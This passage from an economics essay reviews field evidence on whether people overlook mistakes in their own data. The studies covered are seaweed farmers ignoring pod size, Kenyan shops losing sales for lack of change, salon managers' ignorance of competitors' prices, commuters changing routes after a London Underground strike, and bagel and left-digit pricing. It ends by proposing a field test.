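The farmers did well on distance, which they tracked, but badly on pod size, which they didn't. Lack of data can't fully explain this. Because they ignored size, they planted a mixture every season, and a farmer's small and large pods differed by 39 grams on average, about a third of the usual weight. Each harvest therefore contained evidence about the effect of size, but nobody examined it.

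The farmers helped to plant, weigh and harvest the trial pods, so they saw all the raw results. This had no detectable effect on the weight of their own pods in the next growing cycle, which fell by 2 grams relative to a control group's, with a standard error of 4.4. The researchers then gave each farmer a table of the returns from each method on his own plot, pointed out the best one and discussed it with him. Two months later, the share who reported changing a technique was 16 percentage points higher than the control group's experience would predict. In the control group, 11% reported a change.

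The measured effect on pods was weaker. The table increased their weight by about 7 grams relative to the control group, but this was significant only at the 10% level, and not even at that level when Hanna and colleagues compared each farmer with himself. Pods in both groups had shrunk since the first survey, by about 14 grams in the control group and 7 among the farmers who got the table. The average may understate how much individual farmers changed, because the researchers advised some to use bigger pods and others to use smaller ones. The difference between the two follow-up surveys is also clearer than either result alone, since chance would produce one that large less than 2% of the time.

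Hanna and colleagues explain the farmers' behaviour with Schwartzstein's model of selective attention. A farmer gives pod size some probability π of mattering, and if he ignores it, he sets it at random. Suppose that attending to size costs him 1 per season and that the right size would earn him an extra 20. With only two seasons, he pays 1 in the first and expects to gain π × (20 − 1) in the second, so he attends only if

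19π > 1

which means that π must be above about 5%. But these farmers had many seasons ahead of them. With 100 more harvests, and no discounting, a π of 0.05% would be enough. Either attention costs far more than this, or the farmers were nearly certain that size didn't matter.

If the farmers were good Bayesians, their belief that pod size was irrelevant wasn't dogmatic, since the table changed it. The survey doesn't show how certain they were, because it recorded whether they knew the size of their pods, not how sure they were that size didn't matter. A farmer who thought size mattered but found it too much trouble to measure would also have answered "I don't know."

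Hanna and colleagues consider several other explanations. If careful cutting took too much work to be worthwhile, farmers would have had no reason to respond to the table. If they couldn't do the arithmetic, they should have got the spacing wrong too. The differences in size were also large enough to see or feel. Hanna and colleagues also raise an objection that is harder to dismiss. A farmer can still see the distance between pods at harvest, but by then every pod has grown, and he would have to remember its original size. Size is therefore harder to learn about, whatever the farmer believes. The farmers also knew that they would receive their results later, so they had less reason to work them out for themselves.

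The trial is good evidence that people with long experience can overlook valuable information in their own data. But the farmers who changed did so after somebody showed them the answer, so the trial doesn't show incidental learning.

### Questions that make owners count

In Kenya, many small shops lose sales because they can't give change for a large note. Beaman, Magruder and Robinson (2014), in *Minding Small Change among Small Firms in Kenya*, estimated that this cost the average firm 5–8% of its profits. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's summary, *Credit, Change, and Lost Sales*, in the previous week more than half of the firms had lost at least one sale this way, and owners had spent over two hours looking for coins and small notes.

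Each owner must have noticed these lost sales as the customers walked out, but apparently hadn't added them up. In one experiment, Beaman and colleagues surveyed firms every week about lost sales. In another, they told owners how much they were losing. Both led owners to manage their change differently and lose fewer sales.

The weekly questions are the more interesting treatment because they contained no answers. J-PAL's *Credit, Change, and Lost Sales*, another summary of the research, notes that they offered no training or direct information and probably worked as a reminder. They may also have given owners a reason to keep a tally, as a reporting duty does in the theory.

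However, asking owners about lost sales every week also suggests to them that lost sales are important, so those who respond may be following that suggestion. We also don't know what the owners believed beforehand. Owners who spent two hours a week looking for coins must have thought that change mattered, but they may have been sure that they already kept about the right amount, or found it a nuisance to get more.

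Nail salon managers come closer to the theory's certain agent, because many of them thought they already had the information they lacked. In *The Value of Competitor Information*, Kim (2020) worked with the review site Yelp, whose staff made ordinary marketing visits to 3,218 salons in and around New York, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Chicago. About half of the salons, chosen at random, also got a postcard comparing their price for a regular manicure with those of the nine nearest salons. A manager could have collected the same prices by telephone in less than nine minutes.

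Before handing over the postcard, the visitor asked each salon's manager who its main competitors were and what they charged. Of the managers, 46% couldn't name any competitors and 58% couldn't say what their competitors charged. In the following months, 17% of the salons without a postcard changed their price, and the postcard raised this share by about 3 percentage points. Salons that had been cheaper than their nearest competitor tended to raise their prices, and those that had been more expensive tended to lower them.

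Kim also interviewed managers at 25 other salons. They first said that information about competitors' prices would be useless because they already knew the prices. When Kim asked for details, most couldn't give them, and one manager realised that the last check had been about ten years earlier. A manager who takes for granted that an old price is still correct sees no value in checking it, however easy that would be.

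To test this, Kim returned to the salons that hadn't received a postcard and offered them the same information free. Half heard the offer first, and half first answered questions about their nearest competitors. In early results, with about half of the salons visited, managers who answered the questions first, and so found out how much they knew, were more likely to want the information. The published version of *The Value of Competitor Information* concludes only that inattention may explain why managers knew so little.

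This result complicates the main comparison. Only the salons that got a postcard had to answer questions during the original visits, so the questions may have caused some of the price changes. If so, a few managers changed their prices after discovering that they didn't know what they thought they knew. That is closer to finding an error in a model than reading a price list is, but the managers made the discovery because a visitor tested them.

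It's also unclear how much the salons gained. Those that received a postcard got about 15% more calls, page views and requests for directions on Yelp, but only about 3 salons in 100 changed their prices because of it. If price changes explain the whole gain, interest in those salons must have become about six times as high. Even if the postcard also led to better prices at the 17% that would have changed their prices anyway, interest across both groups would have had to rise by about 75%. Something else, or chance, probably contributed.

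Hanna and colleagues discuss a similar but larger intervention, published in 2013, in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free consulting to a random selection of Indian textile plants. Productivity rose by 17%. Some of the advice was only to use information that the plants already produced, for example by recording defects separately for each design. Unlike the ignorant outsiders in Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues' corollary, the consultants already knew which practices worked elsewhere.

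In the randomised trial described in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2019), Camuffo and colleagues trained founders of new firms to treat the assumptions behind their ideas as hypotheses. Such training could help founders find errors, but through deliberate testing rather than incidental learning, since a founder who sets out to test an assumption already thinks it might be false. The tests would show incidental learning only if they revealed an error in another assumption that the founder had never thought of testing.

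### Two days without the usual route

A 48-hour strike on the London Underground in February 2014 closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of that time. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to find out whether commuters went back to their old routes after the strike. They followed 18,113 people who travelled in the morning rush hour on every ordinary working day over four weeks and on at least one day of the strike.

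Commuters who left their usual route during the strike also used it less afterwards, with a fall 5.7 percentage points larger than among those who had kept to their route. Larcom and colleagues also looked at commuters who had made the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. A week after it ended, those who had left their route during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely to be making a different journey than those who hadn't.

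A weakness of this comparison is that people partly choose whether to leave their route, and someone who does so readily during a strike may do so at other times too. Commuters have no say in which stations close, so it's safer to compare people whose usual station closed with everyone else. By this measure, the differences shrink from 5.7 to 0.9 points and from 5.4 to 2.6 points. Larcom and colleagues think these smaller figures are too low, because many people in the comparison group also had to find a new route when a station where they changed trains closed. The true differences probably lie between the two sets of figures.

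The new routes were faster. People who had left their route during the strike shortened their journeys by about 1%, or 20 seconds out of 32 minutes, relative to those who had not. This average includes those who went back to their old route. If only about 5% found a better one and they accounted for the whole saving, they saved nearly seven minutes each way on average.

The Underground map may have helped to hide these routes, because it shows how stations connect but distorts the distances between them. By one estimate, the correlation between distances on the map and real distances is only 0.22. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are 260 metres apart, but people still take the train between them. Larcom and colleagues found that commuters were generally more likely to change stations after the strike if the map was badly distorted around the station they had been using. There is also weaker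 evidence that people on slow lines were more likely to switch.

These commuters could explore without doubting their usual route. In ordinary weeks, they could learn about another route only by taking it, as in a bandit problem, and someone who was sure that her own route was best had no reason to try one. The strike made that route unavailable, so she was unsure how best to get to work that morning. She looked for another way, and what she learned was also useful after the strike.

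The commuters' case resembles incidental learning more than the farmers' or the salon managers' does, since nobody told the commuters that they had been making a mistake. But the travel records don't show what the commuters believed. A commuter who switched may have been certain that her old route was the fastest, or she may have suspected for years that there was a better one without looking for it. In the second case, her model already included the possibility of a better route, and the strike only prompted her to try another one.

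Could the trouble of searching explain why people hadn't looked before? Larcom and colleagues use a rule from the economist Martin Weitzman, according to which a person should keep trying new options as long as

c < E[ max(x − z, 0) ]

Here c is the cost of trying the next option, x is what that option might be worth, and z is the value of the best one found so far. They suppose that a trial saves 40 seconds a day for four years, and they value commuting time using survey data on life satisfaction. The right side comes to about £380. A commuter who was searching sensibly would therefore have left another route untried only if one morning on it was so unpleasant that she wouldn't do it for £380.

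That figure depends on a high value of time. Forty seconds a day for four years is about 11 hours, which is worth roughly £140 at the average Londoner's take-home pay. The comparison based on closed stations suggests a smaller saving, worth about £60. Most people would try another route for a morning for £60. But a person may have to try several routes more than once to find a better one, because trains are sometimes late. In the abstract of the published article, Larcom and colleagues say only that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain the behaviour.

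They conclude that commuters underestimate the value of experimenting. A commuter who is certain that she has the best route would be an extreme case, since she puts that value, the right side of the rule, at zero. Habit could also explain why commuters don't experiment, because someone who leaves home half asleep doesn't compare routes. It explains their behavior after the strike less convincingly, since two days are hardly enough to form a new habit. One commuter in the data, for instance, alternated between the old and new routes for a while before settling on the new one.

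Fear of losses can also keep people from exploring, even when they know they are unsure. Killeen studied small retailers in Kenya who could stock a new product without knowing how well it would sell. An insurance contract that reduced both the risk of a loss and the expected profit raised adoption by 50%. It would not have raised adoption among retailers who cared only about average profit. In a second experiment, temporarily reducing the risk led retailers to stock a profitable product permanently. A brief change in conditions had a lasting effect in London too, but the obstacle in Kenya was risk rather than certainty. A lasting response to a temporary change therefore doesn't show what had been holding people back.

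### Mistakes in prices

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues' example is based on a real bagel business, which Steven Levitt analyzed in a paper published in 2016. The business was good at deciding how many bagels to supply but bad at setting prices, which Levitt attributed to limited feedback. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues reply that Levitt found the pricing mistake in the same data the seller had, so the problem looks more like limited attention.

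Their theory fits the contrast between quantities and prices, since sellers' accounts can reveal mistakes about sales at the prices they charge but not at other prices. But this doesn't rule out Levitt's explanation. The bagel seller sees unsold bagels every day, but he can see the effect of a price only when he changes it, and even then he has to separate it from the weather, the season and everything else that affects sales. An economist can do this with old records, but the seller might be unable to, or might get it wrong. He might also have had other reasons for not charging the most profitable price. A single business, with no record of how sure the seller was about his prices, isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

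Large retailers should find it easier to discover their errors, since they have plenty of data and can hire analysts. Many of their customers show left-digit bias. They pay too much attention to the first digit of a price, so $4.99 seems much cheaper than $5.00. If 100 people would buy a product at $4.99 and only 90 at $5.00, the extra cent reduces revenue from $499 to $450. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite work by Avner Strulov-Shlain (2022) and by John List and colleagues (2023) as part of their evidence that firms persistently fail to allow for predictable patterns in demand.

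A manager who assumes that demand changes smoothly with price, as the ride-hailing firm in the theory does, could miss this jump even if she studied prices carefully. She might draw a straight line through the figures to estimate how much sales fall, on average, for each 10 cents she adds. She would get her estimate, but the line would spread the sudden fall at $5.00 over all the other prices. To discover her mistake, she would need a reason to look at sales at $4.99 and $5.00 separately.

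This explanation is plausible, but the pricing alone doesn't establish it. A firm may know about the bias and still keep its prices because its managers follow old rules of thumb, or because nobody gets a bonus for changing prices. If a retailer ends every price in 99, it also has no sales at round prices to learn from.

### What a field test would need

To test incidental learning in the field, researchers would need people who share a false belief and have access to data that contradict it. They would then make some of these people, chosen at random, unsure about a different question that the same data could answer. Nobody would mention the false belief or point to the evidence against it. If the theory is right, the people given the extra question should be more likely than the others to give up the false belief.

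The Kenyan shops would be a good place to test this. An experiment could recruit owners who are sure that they hardly ever lose a sale for lack of change, and offer them all a free weekly delivery of coins, starting the following month. Half would have to choose between Monday and Thursday, and the other half would be assigned one of those days. An owner who has to choose needs to know on which days she runs short, so she has a reason to keep count, and her count would also show how many sales she is losing. Both groups would get the same hint that coins are important, so the hint couldn't explain a difference between them.

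The studies so far differ from such a test in several ways.

| Case | Was the decision-maker certain? | Were the data at hand? | What exposed the mistake? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seaweed farmers | Unknown; most had no opinion about pod size | Yes, in every harvest | A table with the answer |
| Kenyan shops | Unknown | Yes, one lost sale at a time | Questions or figures about the loss itself |
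| Nail salons | Often sure that they knew competitors' prices | Yes, by telephone | A list of prices, and perhaps the questions before it |
| London commuters | Unknown | Only by taking another route | Closed stations |
| Bagel seller | Unknown | Yes, in old records | An economist's analysis |

None of these studies meets the standard. The strike study comes closest in one respect, because commuters learned something while trying to solve a different problem, and the salon experiment comes closest in another, because Kim asked managers what they thought they knew. No study does both, and none randomly assigns people to be unsure about something else.

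Doing so poses a practical difficulty. To confirm that people hold a false belief, researchers normally have to ask about it, and the results from Kenya and the salons suggest that even a few questions can make people pay attention. One solution would be to question a separate random sample of owners from the same towns, and not question those in the experiment until it is over.
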